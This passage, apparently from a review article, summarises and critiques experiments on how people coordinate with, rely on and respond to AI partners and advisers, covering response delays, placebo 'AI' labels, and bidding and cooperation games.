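In *A dual recurrent neural network model of human-like motion for artificial agents*, Knorr, Bremer and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of labels by not telling people who their partner was. In their virtual-reality mirror game, 38 people faced an avatar and tried to move one arm in time with the avatar's. In each round, the researchers told them to lead, follow or improvise together with no fixed leader. Another participant controlled the avatar in half the rounds, and neural networks trained on recordings of earlier games controlled it in the rest.

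The artificial partner moved more slowly than people did, and people moved more slowly when following it than when following a person. They were responding to its movements, but they had been instructed to copy their partner, so the result does not show that they became more cautious.

Improvising was a better test of who adapts, because nobody had to follow. Human pairs divided the leading about equally, but people led the artificial partner more than they followed it. They didn't seem to notice, since they afterwards rated the division as roughly equal. They also moved more slowly when improvising with the artificial partner than when leading it, which may mean they were adjusting to its pace.

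The artificial partner adapted less well than a human follower did. It followed people with a longer and more regular delay and matched their speed less closely. People moved faster with both kinds of partner as the session went on. The difference in speed between partners stayed about the same in human pairs but grew when one partner was artificial. Knorr and colleagues suggest that people were testing what the artificial partner could do, although most participants were not aware of using such a strategy.

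After each round, people guessed whether their partner was human, and they were right about 74 percent of the time, so hiding the partner's identity did not entirely remove the influence of beliefs. People felt more sympathy for a partner they took to be human, whether or not they were right. But the researchers did not control what people believed, so a pleasant round may have led people to guess that their partner was human, rather than the belief making the round more pleasant.

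### Herding with an artificial partner

An artificial partner can also move in ways that help people find a better strategy. *Human-inspired strategies for controlling swarm systems* (Nalepka, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which two players herd small objects into a circle. The objects drift at random and flee when a player comes near. Most pairs begin by dividing the area in two, and each player chases the object on their side that has strayed furthest. Some pairs discover that sweeping back and forth around the whole herd, like a moving fence, works better.

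The researchers built an artificial player that could do both. It chose its target with the same rule, and an equation controlled its angle θ around the centre of the circle:

θ″ + bθ′ + βθ′³ + γθ²θ′ + ε(θ − θ<sub>T</sub>) = (θ′ − θ′<sub>P</sub>)[A + B(θ − θ<sub>P</sub>)²]

The primes mark rates of change, and θ<sub>T</sub> and θ<sub>P</sub> are the angles of the target and the partner. When b is positive, the player behaves like a weight on a damped spring and settles at the target's angle. Once the furthest object is close enough to the circle, b becomes negative and the player starts to swing back and forth. The terms with β and γ stop the swings from growing without limit. The right-hand side links the player's movement to the partner's, so the two can settle into sweeping in the same direction or in opposite directions.

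Newcomers played with another newcomer, a human expert or this artificial player, all shown as similar avatars. Teams with the artificial player did about as well as those with the human expert, and people developed the same rhythms with it as human pairs did. Afterwards, 63 percent of those who had played with it thought it was a person.

A team's score includes the artificial player's own herding, so it does not show how much the human learned. The review describes a later experiment that gives better evidence. People who had trained with the artificial player then played new versions of the task with other people who had received the same training. They did at least as well as people who had trained with a human expert, so what they had learned was still useful without the artificial player.

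The pilots in the spacecraft study had a human partner they believed was an AI and did worse, while most of the herders had an artificial partner they believed was human and did well. Differences between the tasks could produce this contrast without any effect of belief, because a skilled herder can contain much of the herd alone, while even a skilled speed pilot can't steer.

### Dividing the space in a paddle game

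In the herding experiments, the artificial player differed from a newcomer in several ways. In *Collaboration Variability in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Blancas, Maffei and colleagues (2020) changed only how much of the space the partner covered. In their Pong-like game, a person and an artificial partner moved paddles along the bottom of a screen to catch falling targets. The team scored if either caught the target and lost a point if the paddles collided. The "Middle" partner covered half of the screen, the "Wider" partner moved into the person's half, and the "Narrower" partner covered less than its own half. All three moved at the same speed.

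The researchers estimated the chance P that a person would go for a target:

P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(20d + b)</sup>)

Here d is the partner's distance from the target minus the person's own, as a share of the screen's width. The person is equally likely to go for the target or leave it when d = −b/20. If b = 2, for example, this happens when the partner is closer to the target by a tenth of the screen's width.

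The participants were 15 autistic and 15 non-autistic young people. In both groups, b was higher with the Narrower partner than with the other two, so people went for more of the targets near it. The study reports no significant difference in b between the Middle and Wider partners. The study is therefore good evidence that people fill a gap their partner leaves, but not that they give way to a partner that takes over their space.

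Even this evidence has a problem like the censoring in the balloon tasks. The analysis used the players' positions at the moment one of them caught the target. If the partner reaches a target first, or its paddle blocks the way, the person may appear to have chosen to leave a target they meant to catch.

In the final part of the game, the partner changed at random from one target to the next, and only its colour identified it. Predictions based on people's earlier play with each partner were 97 percent accurate for the non-autistic group and 74 percent for the autistic group. Blancas and colleagues conclude that the non-autistic group had learned how each partner behaved and could use this knowledge when the partner changed. That may be right, but many targets fell clearly on one side, so predictions based on the wrong partner could also have often been accurate.

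### Corrections faster than intention

People may also adjust to a partner before they have time to decide to. Sullivan, Buggeln and colleagues (2026), in *Involuntary feedback responses reflect a representation of partner actions*, studied this in human pairs. Each person held the handle of a robotic arm, and together they moved a cursor that stayed midway between their hands. Each had to bring the cursor into their own target and could also see their partner's. Targets were either 1 centimetre wide, which required accurate steering, or 20 centimetres wide, which left plenty of room for error.

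Partway through some movements, the cursor jumped 3 centimetres to one side. Each hand contributed half of the cursor's movement, so a person correcting the jump alone would have to move 6 centimetres, but only 3 if the partner corrected equally. It therefore makes sense to correct less when the partner is likely to correct too.

To measure the earliest response, the researchers sometimes held both people's hands on a straight path and recorded how hard each person pushed sideways. They focused on 180 to 230 milliseconds after the cursor jumped, which is too early for a deliberate response. In a second experiment, the targets jumped instead. Each experiment had 24 pairs.

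In both experiments, people with a wide target pushed harder when their partner's target was narrow than when it was wide. They gained nothing by doing so, because their success depended only on their own target, and the researchers had told them this. In the first experiment, people with a narrow target pushed less when their partner's target was also narrow, as if they expected help. In the second, this difference was not significant in the earliest period but appeared soon afterwards.

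Sullivan and colleagues compared these results with four mathematical models of a person who tries to keep a cost low:

total cost = own cost + α × partner's cost

In the models, each person tries to avoid missing their target while limiting the effort of moving. The parameter α is the weight they give to their partner's needs, from 0 if they ignore them to 1 if they count them equally with their own. In one of the models with α = 0, the person also expects the partner to do nothing. The results best matched a model with α = 0.5, in which people predict their partner's corrections and spend some effort on helping, but care more about their own target.

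The paper considers two explanations that do not require a model of the partner. People may have learned how far they needed to move to correct the cursor in each condition, but this would not explain why they helped when their own target was wide. Or they may have reacted to any narrow target on the screen, but they pushed harder when the narrow target was their own. Neither explanation accounts for all the results alone, but the two together might, if people learned how much correction each condition needed and also reacted weakly to their partner's narrow target.

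The early responses were similar in the first and second halves of each condition, so people may have relied mainly on the target they could see rather than on what they learned from their partner's movements. They could also have learned from those movements within the first few trials.

Sullivan and colleagues know of no earlier study that looked for a partner's influence on responses this fast. Neither experiment included an artificial partner, but one of the paper's reviewers suggested human-AI interaction as a next step. A program could control the other half of the cursor, with a visible target of its own, and sometimes fail to make the corrections its target required. If people's earliest responses changed only when the program's behaviour changed, those responses would depend on what the partner does, whereas if they changed with the displayed target alone, they would depend on what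 people believed the partner was trying to do.

### Giving each partner separate controls

The pairs in the cursor task could make up for each other's errors because both moved the same cursor. The spacecraft had separate controls, as does the version of the video game Lunar Lander used in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026). One partner controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters, so neither can land the craft alone. Simmons and colleagues chose a strict division because people often take back much of a shared task when they distrust an agent or find that predicting it takes too much effort. A limitation of the balancing task, by contrast, was that people could ignore the arrows.

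The paper has no results yet for people playing with an agent. Its only human data come from a pilot in which 20 newcomers each played ten rounds alone with both sets of controls. They pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times per second on average, compared with 6.12 for ordinary AI players. Simmons and colleagues also trained AI players with human-like limits, such as a delay of roughly 140 to 190 milliseconds before each response and an inability to notice small changes in speed or tilt. These players pressed the side thrusters 1.62 times per second and resembled people more closely than the ordinary AI players did on 15 of 22 measures, but they were still easy to tell apart from people.

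The pilot also suggests why press counts from different groups of people are hard to interpret. On average, players held the main engine on for 562 milliseconds at a time, but the standard deviation between players was 171 milliseconds, even though they were all playing alone. In a small study, such differences could look like a response to the partner.

The planned experiment avoids this problem by comparing each person with themselves. One hundred people will play 20 rounds alone, then 20 with each of four kinds of agent in random order, and then 20 alone again. The main analysis will compare scores. If the researchers also record presses, as they did in the pilot, they can see whether people correct more often with a partner than alone, and whether this depends on how the partner flies.

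## How an AI's delays change people's pace and reliance

The drone AI's late colour could have affected operators in several ways. A delay can slow the work and give people time to form their own view before they see the AI's. People may also take it as a sign that the AI is working hard, or that something is wrong. Researchers have studied all of these effects, but mostly in tasks with no time limit.

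### Slower feedback and slower work

In *Impact of delayed response on wearable cognitive assistance* (Olguín Muñoz, Klatzky and colleagues, 2021), 40 students added and removed LEGO bricks by following instructions on a screen. A camera filmed the board, and the next instruction appeared once the software recognised that the step was complete. Without telling the students, the researchers delayed the software's response by up to 3 seconds, keeping each delay constant for 4, 8 or 12 steps before changing it. The task had 169 steps, according to *Realistic modeling of human timings for Wearable Cognitive Assistance* (Olguín Muñoz, Klatzky and colleagues, 2022), which reuses the data.

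Late instructions make the whole task longer, so the researchers timed only the students' own part, from when an instruction appeared to when the student completed the step. This took 12 percent longer with a 1.65-second delay than with no added delay, and 26 percent longer with a 3-second delay. With no added delay, students got faster with practice, doing the last four steps of a 12-step run 36 percent faster than the first four. With the 3-second delay, they hardly sped up.

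The slowing continued after the long delay ended. In the first four steps with no added delay, students who had just worked with a long delay were slower than those who had just worked with a short one. The same happened when the new delay was 2.7 or 3 seconds, but the difference was not significant when it was 1.65 seconds.

This after-effect is better evidence than the overall slowing because it avoids a measurement problem. With a 3-second delay, the software checked the board only about every 3 seconds. If it missed a finished step, perhaps because a hand was in the way, the student would appear to have taken 3 seconds longer. Such failures could make people seem slower at long delays even if they weren't, but they cannot explain why students with the same delay worked at different speeds depending on the previous delay.

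Stress does not seem to be the cause. Heart rate and skin conductance showed no trend with delay, and every student completed every step correctly. Olguín Muñoz and colleagues suggest that delays stop people from turning the steps into a routine, so they have to keep thinking about each one. A simpler possibility is that students who expected a wait looked away and noticed the next instruction late. The researchers filmed the students' faces but did not analyse the footage, which might have shown whether they looked away.

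They also report that more neurotic students were more sensitive to delay, based on a correlation of 0.40 between neuroticism and time taken in the longest run with the longest delay. But the 2022 paper found an effect of neuroticism at every delay, so these students may have been slower regardless of delay.

The only behaviour the experiment measured was people's pace. The students had no wrong advice to reject, so the experiment could not test whether delays change reliance.

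Long waits can also make people stop sooner. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and can vote for the better answer. Visitors asked a second question in 23 percent of conversations, and each doubling of the wait lowered that figure by about 1.3 percentage points. Estimates based only on slowdowns from busy servers were similar, so the effect probably does not come from harder questions taking longer to answer. Most of the drop in second questions occurred in the slowest fifth of conversations, where typical waits were about a minute or more.

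### Pauses and "thinking" messages

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested whether delays could improve reliance. People answered 30 two-choice school science questions. They first answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. After learning which answer was right, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI was right 71 percent of the time, and people working alone were right 67 percent.

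In an earlier part of the study, doctors' reliance on the AI varied with their trust ratings. When they disagreed with the AI about a diagnosis, they accepted 26 percent of its wrong answers if their trust was high and 8 percent if it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct answers if their trust was low and 40 percent otherwise.

The researchers therefore applied the delays only when trust was very high or low. In one group of 30, people whose last trust rating was above 8 had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the AI's answer before giving their own final answer, and the program asked them to consider the advice carefully. In another, people whose last rating was below 5 had to wait 10 seconds for the AI's answer and saw a message that it was thinking, although it did no extra reasoning during that time.

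The main measure, total inappropriate reliance, was the share of wrong advice people accepted plus the share of correct advice they rejected. The pauses reduced inappropriate reliance when trust was high and made final answers more accurate. The "thinking" message did little to improve either.

These results do not show that real time to think works and a pretence of thinking fails, because the two delays also came at different points and at opposite levels of trust, and were meant to prevent opposite mistakes. A pause after the advice might have helped people with low trust too. In another of the paper's experiments, the AI explained its answer when trust was low, and people then rejected correct advice less often. But they also had to wait 15 seconds before giving a final answer, so part of the benefit may have come from the wait.

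The pause also came after people had given their own answer, so it gave them time to weigh the advice rather than to form a view before seeing it.

More time does not always help people tell right advice from wrong. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision rejected more of the AI's advice, both wrong and correct. This is a correlation, and people may have taken longer because they already doubted the AI.

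### Advice on request or after a first answer

Another way to give people time is to hold the advice back until they ask for it or have answered. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* reports three experiments of this kind, in which people decided at their own pace whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right 92.5 percent of the time. All three measured behaviour, and the third also measured self-reported confidence.

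In the first, 80 people saw the AI's verdict from the start on half the pairs and had to press a key to see it on the other half. They asked for it only 26.5 percent of the time. They followed it more often when they had asked for it than when it appeared automatically, probably because they asked when they were unsure. When they did not ask, they made fewer mistakes on pairs the AI had got wrong, but more on pairs it had got right. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two arrangements.

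In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict but sometimes had to ask for a score showing how similar the AI rated the faces. They asked for the score on 12 percent of pairs when the verdict was right and 20 percent when it was wrong, so they had some sense of when to doubt it. They followed the verdict less often after asking, but the score may not have been the cause, since they may have asked because they already doubted the verdict.

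In the third experiment, 86 people followed late advice less often than advice shown from the start. But that comparison is unfair, because late advice appeared only when it contradicted a person's first answer. Counting final answers on all pairs, including those where no advice appeared, gives a different result. The figures below are the paper's shares of all answers divided by how often the AI was right or wrong.

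| Final answers that were wrong | Advice from the start | Advice only after a conflicting answer |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| When the AI was wrong | 28% | 38% |

Late advice therefore led to better answers when the AI was right and worse ones when it was wrong. On the pairs the AI got wrong, 26 percent of people's first answers matched its mistake, so no advice appeared and they had no reason to reconsider. In another 12 percent of cases, people started with the correct answer and switched to the AI's wrong one. People who saw the same kind of wrong advice from the start made mistakes only 28 percent of the time, barely more often than people who answered without advice.

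This weakens the case that the drone AI's delay protected operators by letting them look first. However, the AI misjudged only three of the pairs each person saw under each arrangement. People may also have been less careful with their first answers because they expected the AI to object if they were wrong.

The confidence ratings suggest that people are reluctant to give up an answer once they have committed to it. Participants were more confident when they correctly kept their first answer than when they made a mistake. But when they correctly switched to the AI's answer, they were no more confident than when they made a mistake.

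### Delay as a sign of effort

Earlier findings conflict on whether people judge slower algorithms to be more or less accurate. In a 2020 study by Efendić and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues describe, people judged slow algorithms' predictions to be less accurate and relied on them less. They took slowness as a sign of effort, but they thought prediction should be easy for an algorithm, so they did not give it credit for the effort. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, cite earlier work in which people judged slower algorithmic advice to be more accurate.

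Tan and colleagues randomly assigned 240 people to a chatbot that began its answers after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Once an answer began, the text appeared at the same speed for everyone. Each person did three tasks that involved either creating something, such as a slogan, or giving advice, such as replying to a friend considering a career change. The researchers logged what people did and then asked them to rate the answers from 1 to 7.

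| Delay before the answer began | 2 seconds | 9 seconds | 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who noticed a delay | 27% | 66% | 82% |
| Average rating for thoughtfulness | 5.76 | 6.09 | 6.11 |

People also rated the answers as more useful after 9 seconds (6.44) than after 2 seconds (6.19), but not significantly more useful after 20. The evidence on usefulness is weaker, because the difference would not be significant after a standard correction for testing seven ratings.

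The delay changed these opinions without detectably changing behaviour. People sent about as many prompts and copied text about as often at every delay, and their trust ratings did not differ significantly either. They had to finish the tasks to complete the study, so they were less free to give up than the visitors to compar:IA. The experiment did not test whether they would accept wrong answers more readily after a longer wait.

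Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 45 percent said it had little or no effect on them, 14 percent wondered whether something was wrong with the system or their connection, and 31 percent interpreted it as the chatbot thinking or processing. Participants in *Watching AI Think* (2026), which studied chatbots that display their thinking, also commonly described thinking time as effort. When the chatbot offered expertise, they said the display made them more willing to trust and accept its suggestions. These findings are self-reports, but the "thinking" message in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment had little effect on people's behavior.

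Chen and colleagues found evidence that seeing an answer being written matters more than waiting for it. To save money, compar:IA reused stored answers for a random selection of the questions that the same chatbot had already answered. Stored answers typically appeared in 0.3 seconds, while new ones took 4.3 seconds and appeared gradually.

The same text won 57 percent of votes that picked a winner when it appeared gradually, but 29 percent when it appeared all at once. Voters also called it superficial or incorrect more often when it appeared all at once. The contrast with the other answer, which was usually still appearing, may be part of the reason. But instant answers received fewer thumbs-up even when both answers appeared all at once.

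Among answers that appeared gradually, people did not vote for the slower one detectably more often. People may therefore give credit for work they can watch, or they may find gradual text easier to follow. The votes are opinions about the answers and don't show whether people later relied on them.

### Decisions that take only seconds

None of these experiments limited people to a few seconds for each decision, and a deadline that short changes the effect of a delay. Srinivasan and Thomason's pause gave people 10 extra seconds. The drone AI's delay used up part of a fixed two and a half seconds, so it gave operators more time to look at the object alone but less time to use the colour. The benefit of the pause therefore may not carry over to the drone task, and the same is true of the results for advice that people request or receive after a first answer.

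The results on delay as a sign of effort are no more reliable as a guide here. The drone AI's delays were shorter than 2 seconds, a wait that most participants in Tan and colleagues' study did not notice. An operator waiting for the colour may notice a much shorter delay, but has little time to wonder what it means. Tan and colleagues also warn that even small artificial waits could be risky in time-critical work.

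The LEGO delays were closer in length to the drone AI's, so the effect on pace is the most likely to carry over. But the students lost nothing by slowing down, while a drone operator who does may miss the deadline. If the slowing carries over, it could affect comparisons between fast and slow AIs, because an operator who has just worked with the slow one may begin the next block at a slower pace.

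Experiments on time pressure in general suggest that hurried people rely more on advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on examining tissue samples, a score for how far participants moved towards the AI's advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people under time pressure answered faster when they saw the AI's advice before making a first decision than when they saw it afterwards, with similar accuracy. This suggests that when time is short, making people answer first slows them down with little gain in accuracy.

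Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) used a similar arrangement in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*. People solved logic puzzles to treat as many imaginary alien patients as they could in 20 minutes, with a timer on the screen. They could spend longer on one patient and hurry with the next, which a drone operator cannot do. An exploratory analysis of their response times suggested that people who had always seen the AI's advice before answering learned to use it differently from people who had sometimes had to answer first.

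## Experiments that change only what people are told about their partner

If two groups of people work with partners that behave identically, but each group reads a different description of its partner, any difference in how the groups behave must come from the descriptions. Few of the comparisons so far met this condition. The robot Cozmo behaved differently from the faulty air pump, and Alice, the supposed AI pilot, behaved differently from her human counterparts.

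Keeping the partner's behaviour identical is difficult when the partner reacts to the person. A program may follow the same rules under every description, but if one description makes people bolder in the first round, the program will then be responding to bolder play, and the difference may grow. Experimenters can prevent this by replaying recorded behaviour or using a partner that does nothing. They also need people to believe the description, which is harder if it is false.

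### A bidding contest with true descriptions

*Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (Ferraz and Houf, 2026) used only true descriptions of the other player. Its 1,395 participants played in 1,033 pairs, about two-thirds of which had one person and one AI. The game was competitive, so the other player was an opponent, not a teammate.

In each of 30 rounds, the two players bid for a prize of 100 points, worth 20 pence. Either could click at any moment to raise their bid to 5 points above the highest bid, even if they were already ahead. The round ended when the player who was behind gave up or let 10 seconds pass. Both then paid what they had bid, but only the higher bidder won the prize.

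These rules encourage escalation, in which people keep investing after it stops being worthwhile. A player who has bid 95 against an opponent's 100 loses 95 points by giving up, but only 5 by bidding 105 and winning. The opponent then has the same choice. The typical pair's average price was 50 points, but 14 percent of pairs averaged more than the prize was worth.

The opponent was another person, a program trained to imitate human bidding, or a program trained on the same human games to favour choices that had paid off. Before playing, people read that they faced "a human", "an AI", "an AI trained to imitate humans" or "an AI trained to play optimally", or that there was an even chance of two of these. Others read only that they faced "an opponent". Each type of opponent appeared under several descriptions, so Ferraz and Houf could estimate the two influences separately:

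median price = 56.2 + effect of each opponent named + effect of the opponent faced

The 56.2 is the price when people read only "an opponent" and faced a human. If they read that the opponent was either a human or an optimal AI, and then faced the AI, the predicted price is 56.2 + 6.7 − 8.8 − 9.3 = 44.8. The formula assumes that naming a human as one of two possibilities has the same effect as naming a human for certain.

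| | Change in median price (points) | Change in speed of response |
|---|---|---|
| Description names a human | +6.7* | +4.3% |
| Description names an AI trained to play optimally | −8.8* | +3.9% |
| Description names an AI trained to imitate humans | +0.3 | No clear change |
| Description says only "an AI" | −3.2 | No clear change |
| Opponent is the imitating AI | −9.3* | −14.7% |
| Opponent is the optimising AI | −9.3* | −21.3%* |

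Asterisks mark statistically significant effects. The descriptions changed how far people pushed the bidding but not how quickly they answered an opponent's bid. Actually facing the optimising AI made them take about 27 percent longer to respond, a 21.3 percent drop in speed. The estimates for the descriptions are imprecise, but they rule out a drop in speed of more than about 14 percent for "human" and 10 percent for "optimal".

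People may have slowed down because the programs bid more slowly than human opponents, typically taking 1.07 seconds rather than 0.68. Knorr and colleagues' participants also slowed down with a slower partner, although they were trying to match its movements.

The descriptions mainly affected how often people raised their own bid while ahead. People did this about 1.2 times per round when they were told nothing about their opponent and faced a human. They made 0.6 more of these raises when told the opponent was human and 0.7 fewer when told it was an optimal AI. Neither description clearly changed how often people answered a bid when behind. Ferraz and Houf suggest that a human opponent may bring out a competitive motive, and that raising while ahead may seem futile against a machine that plays optimally. They had not planned this analysis in advance.

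People also raised while ahead about ten more times per round against the programs than against humans. This may be partly because a slower opponent leaves more time for extra raises. The programs also never gave up when they were only one step behind, so people could beat them only by raising while ahead. The extra raises were a response to what the opponent did, and they would probably disappear against a program that gave up sooner.

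### How secure the bidding results are

After the last of the 30 rounds, 78 percent of participants guessed that their opponent had been an AI, including 61 percent of those who had been told it was human. Ferraz and Houf conclude that the "human" description could affect people who did not believe it. That is possible, but participants guessed only at the end and may have believed the description when they started.

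When two people played each other, both had read the same description, so it could have changed the opponent's behaviour as well as the player's. If reading that they faced "a human" made both people bolder, each also met a bolder opponent, which would have raised the price further. The pairs with a program avoid this problem, so a separate estimate for them would be a cleaner test.

A more serious weakness is that the researchers assigned descriptions by session, not by individual. There were only twelve sessions. Those that mentioned an optimal AI all took place between 19 and 22 March, while the one that promised a human took place in February. Other descriptions were also used in March, which helps separate the effect of the description from that of the date. But the researchers calculated uncertainty as if each pair were independent, ignoring differences between sessions. The price effects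 are therefore less certain than a sample of 1,395 suggests.

The stakes were also low. Players with a negative balance received no bonus but owed nothing, so someone far behind could keep bidding at little cost.

### Sham assistants and risk-taking

In two other experiments, with 369 and 100 people, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) told participants that an AI was adjusting the difficulty of word puzzles to suit them, when it was doing nothing (*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*). This raised participants' expectations but did not significantly change how many errors they made.

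Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023), in *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, applied the idea to risk-taking. They fitted people with an electrode cap and told them that an AI would use their brain activity to tune an inaudible sound that would improve their thinking. They said the system was on in half of the rounds and off in the other half, but it never produced any sound.

People saw a set of cards for one second before the cards were turned face down and shuffled too fast to follow. They then turned over as many as they chose. Most cards won 10 or 30 points, but one or three cards lost 250 or 750. The 27 people in the analysis expected to score 480 points with the system on and 347 with it off.

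Despite these expectations, the researchers found no direct effect on the number of cards people turned over. They describe any effect as smaller than one card, but because of how they coded the two conditions, the actual difference is twice their estimate, or about 0.8 more cards with the system on. The plausible range runs from 0.4 fewer to 2 more. People turned over about 19 cards on average, so a modest effect remains possible.

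Villa and colleagues found that people who expected a larger benefit took more risks when they thought the system was on. The paper bases its claim that anticipating augmentation increases risk-taking on this finding. But the researchers did not control how much benefit each person expected, and people who expected more may have differed in other ways. With 27 participants, a few unusual people could also have produced the pattern.

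### Sham assistants, speed and caution

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, followed this work with a test of simple decisions. A letter appeared for a twentieth of a second, and people pressed a key to say which of two similar letters, such as E and F, it was. Everyone did this 200 times after being told that an AI was adjusting the pace to their stress levels, and 200 times after being told that it was switched off. The pace actually varied at random throughout.

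One group read that the AI was reliable and had improved people's performance. The other read that it was unreliable, had made performance worse and had increased stress. Both groups expected to do better with the AI.

| | AI supposedly on | AI supposedly off |
|---|---|---|
| Average response time | 604 ms | 611 ms |
| Correct answers | 90.07% | 89.35% |

In Kloft and colleagues' drift-diffusion fit, people gathered evidence faster, had a shorter non-decision time and were slightly more cautious when told the AI was on. Greater caution alone would have slowed them, so the other two changes must have outweighed it. Whether people had read the good or the bad description made no difference to overall speed or accuracy.

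The differences are very small. People sped up by 23 milliseconds between the first and second halves of the experiment, about three times as much as they did with the sham AI. The standardised difference in speed that Kloft and colleagues report, 0.12, implies that across the 58 people in this analysis the average gap was only about 0.9 times its standard error:

0.12 × √58 = 0.91

The researchers' own analysis gave much stronger support for an effect because they assumed that the sham AI changed everyone's speed by the same amount. Under that assumption, thousands of responses from the same few people count as nearly independent evidence. They appear to have made the same assumption in the drift-diffusion fit, so its finding about caution needs replication. They ran a second study, but it measured only expectations.

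It is also unclear whether belief caused the difference. After the researchers revealed the deception, only 27 of 64 people said they had fully believed in the AI, and the effect was no weaker among those who had doubted it.

von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, found no significant effect on speed or accuracy. Their 28 participants clicked on targets with an ordinary office mouse, which they believed had AI support in two of the three conditions. Average expectations rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale. Some people described the mouse as smoother or faster with the supposed AI, and none suspected a deception.

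The two experiments' results are more similar than their conclusions. A combined measure of speed and accuracy was 0.5 and 1.1 percent higher in the two AI conditions than with the plain mouse, while the sham AI in the letter task made people about 1 percent faster. Von Felten and colleagues' sample was too small to detect a difference of that size. If a sham assistant changes people's speed, the change is probably too small to matter in most shared tasks.

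### Human and AI labels in a group fund

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) studied cooperation in groups of three people and one bot. Half of the groups believed the bot was a human, and half believed it was an AI. In each of ten rounds, every member received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four members. Each token contributed returned 0.375 tokens to the giver and 1.125 to the others combined, so contributing benefited the group but left the giver with fewer tokens.

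People typically contributed 40 to 50 tokens at first and 30 to 40 by the end. Among the 236 people in the analysis, those told their partner was an AI contributed an estimated 0.4 fewer tokens than the other group, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 3.75 fewer to 2.95 more. Mutzner and colleagues had chosen 5 tokens as the smallest difference that would matter, so they concluded that the two groups' contributions were equivalent.

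This comparison adjusts for what people had contributed in the previous round. If a label makes people slightly less generous in every round, part of that effect is already in their earlier contributions, and the adjustment removes it. In the fitted model, 28 percent of any change in a person's contribution carries over to the next round. Dividing the interval's endpoints by 0.72 to allow for this widens it to between 5.2 fewer and 4.1 more, which extends just past the limit. The label's effect still appears to be small, but the evidence for equivalence is weaker than the test suggests.

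The adjustment also leaves out the first round, which had no earlier round to adjust for. That round is arguably the cleanest test of a label's effect, since people had not yet seen what the group would do.

People may also play differently with an AI than with a human even when they cooperate equally on average. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people who could chat with their partner cooperated at least as much with an AI as with a human, but they tended to reciprocate with the human and cooperate unconditionally with the AI. Mutzner and colleagues looked for a difference of this kind and found that people followed the group's previous contributions about equally closely under both labels. However, their estimate is too imprecise to rule out that people in the "human" groups ignored the others' contributions, or that they followed them nearly twice as closely as people in the "AI"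 groups did.

The bot's behaviour made no clear difference to people's contributions either, whether it contributed all 100 tokens every time, contributed nothing or matched the group's previous average. People saw only the group's total, so they could not tell which member had been generous. If they did not respond to how much the bot gave, it is unsurprising that they did not respond to its label.

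### Why descriptions matter in some tasks and not others

The effect of a description does not seem to fade as people gain experience. In the bidding contest, the effects showed no clear trend over 30 rounds. Bonnefon, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and gave some of them false information about whether their partner was a human or a bot. In this two-player game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but only when people did not know they were bots. The bias against bots persisted even after the bots had cooperated for many rounds.

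The same experiment shows that a label can matter even without competition, since its players could gain by cooperating. But the direction of the effect may depend on the type of game. People cooperated less with a partner they knew was a bot, but bid less aggressively against an opponent they thought might be an optimal AI. A general dislike of machines would explain the first result but not the second.

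Pooled feedback better explains the small effect in the group fund. In the bidding contest and the prisoner's dilemma, people had one partner and could see what that partner did. In the group fund, the labelled member was one of four, and people could not see its actions. That member also received only a third of the benefit that a person's contribution gave to others, so even someone who did not care about an AI's winnings had nearly as much reason to contribute.

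How people treat a machine partner can depend heavily on who receives its earnings. In an experiment with 1,198 people, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023, *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*) found that participants were more generous towards a machine, and more willing to reciprocate, if they knew its earnings would go to a person. If an experimenter says only that the partner is "an AI", participants have to guess who receives the earnings, and different guesses could produce different results in otherwise similar games.

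No experiment here directly compares pooled and individual feedback. Mutzner and colleagues' game could be used for this comparison if half of the groups saw each member's contribution next to that member's label.

The description's content may matter too, especially if it implies superior skill. In the bidding contest, the description "trained to play optimally" lowered prices significantly, while "an AI" and "trained to imitate humans" did not. Ferraz and Houf conclude that the content of the description matters, not the distinction between human and machine. But the gap between "optimal" and plain "AI" is 5.6 points, only about 1.2 times its standard error if the two estimates are independent, so Ferraz and Houf have not shown that "optimal" has a larger effect.

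Skill also matters more in some tasks than in others. Pressing an advantage makes more sense against an opponent who might give up than against one who will not. Contributing to a shared fund takes no skill. In the letter task, the AI was only supposed to adjust the pace, so its quality did not affect which letter was correct. This could explain why good and bad descriptions of the AI had the same effect in that task.

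Advice is the case most closely related to reliance, because how often people follow advice should depend on the adviser's skill. Yet in van Maanen and colleagues' X-ray experiments, people agreed with the advice about as often whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from humans. Von Felten and colleagues describe a similar result from Leffrang and Mueller (2023), who found that calling an ordinary statistical model "AI" changed people's opinion of it but not how much they used its advice. Neither study's labels told people how accurate the adviser was.

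## Cooperative games with agents that behave differently

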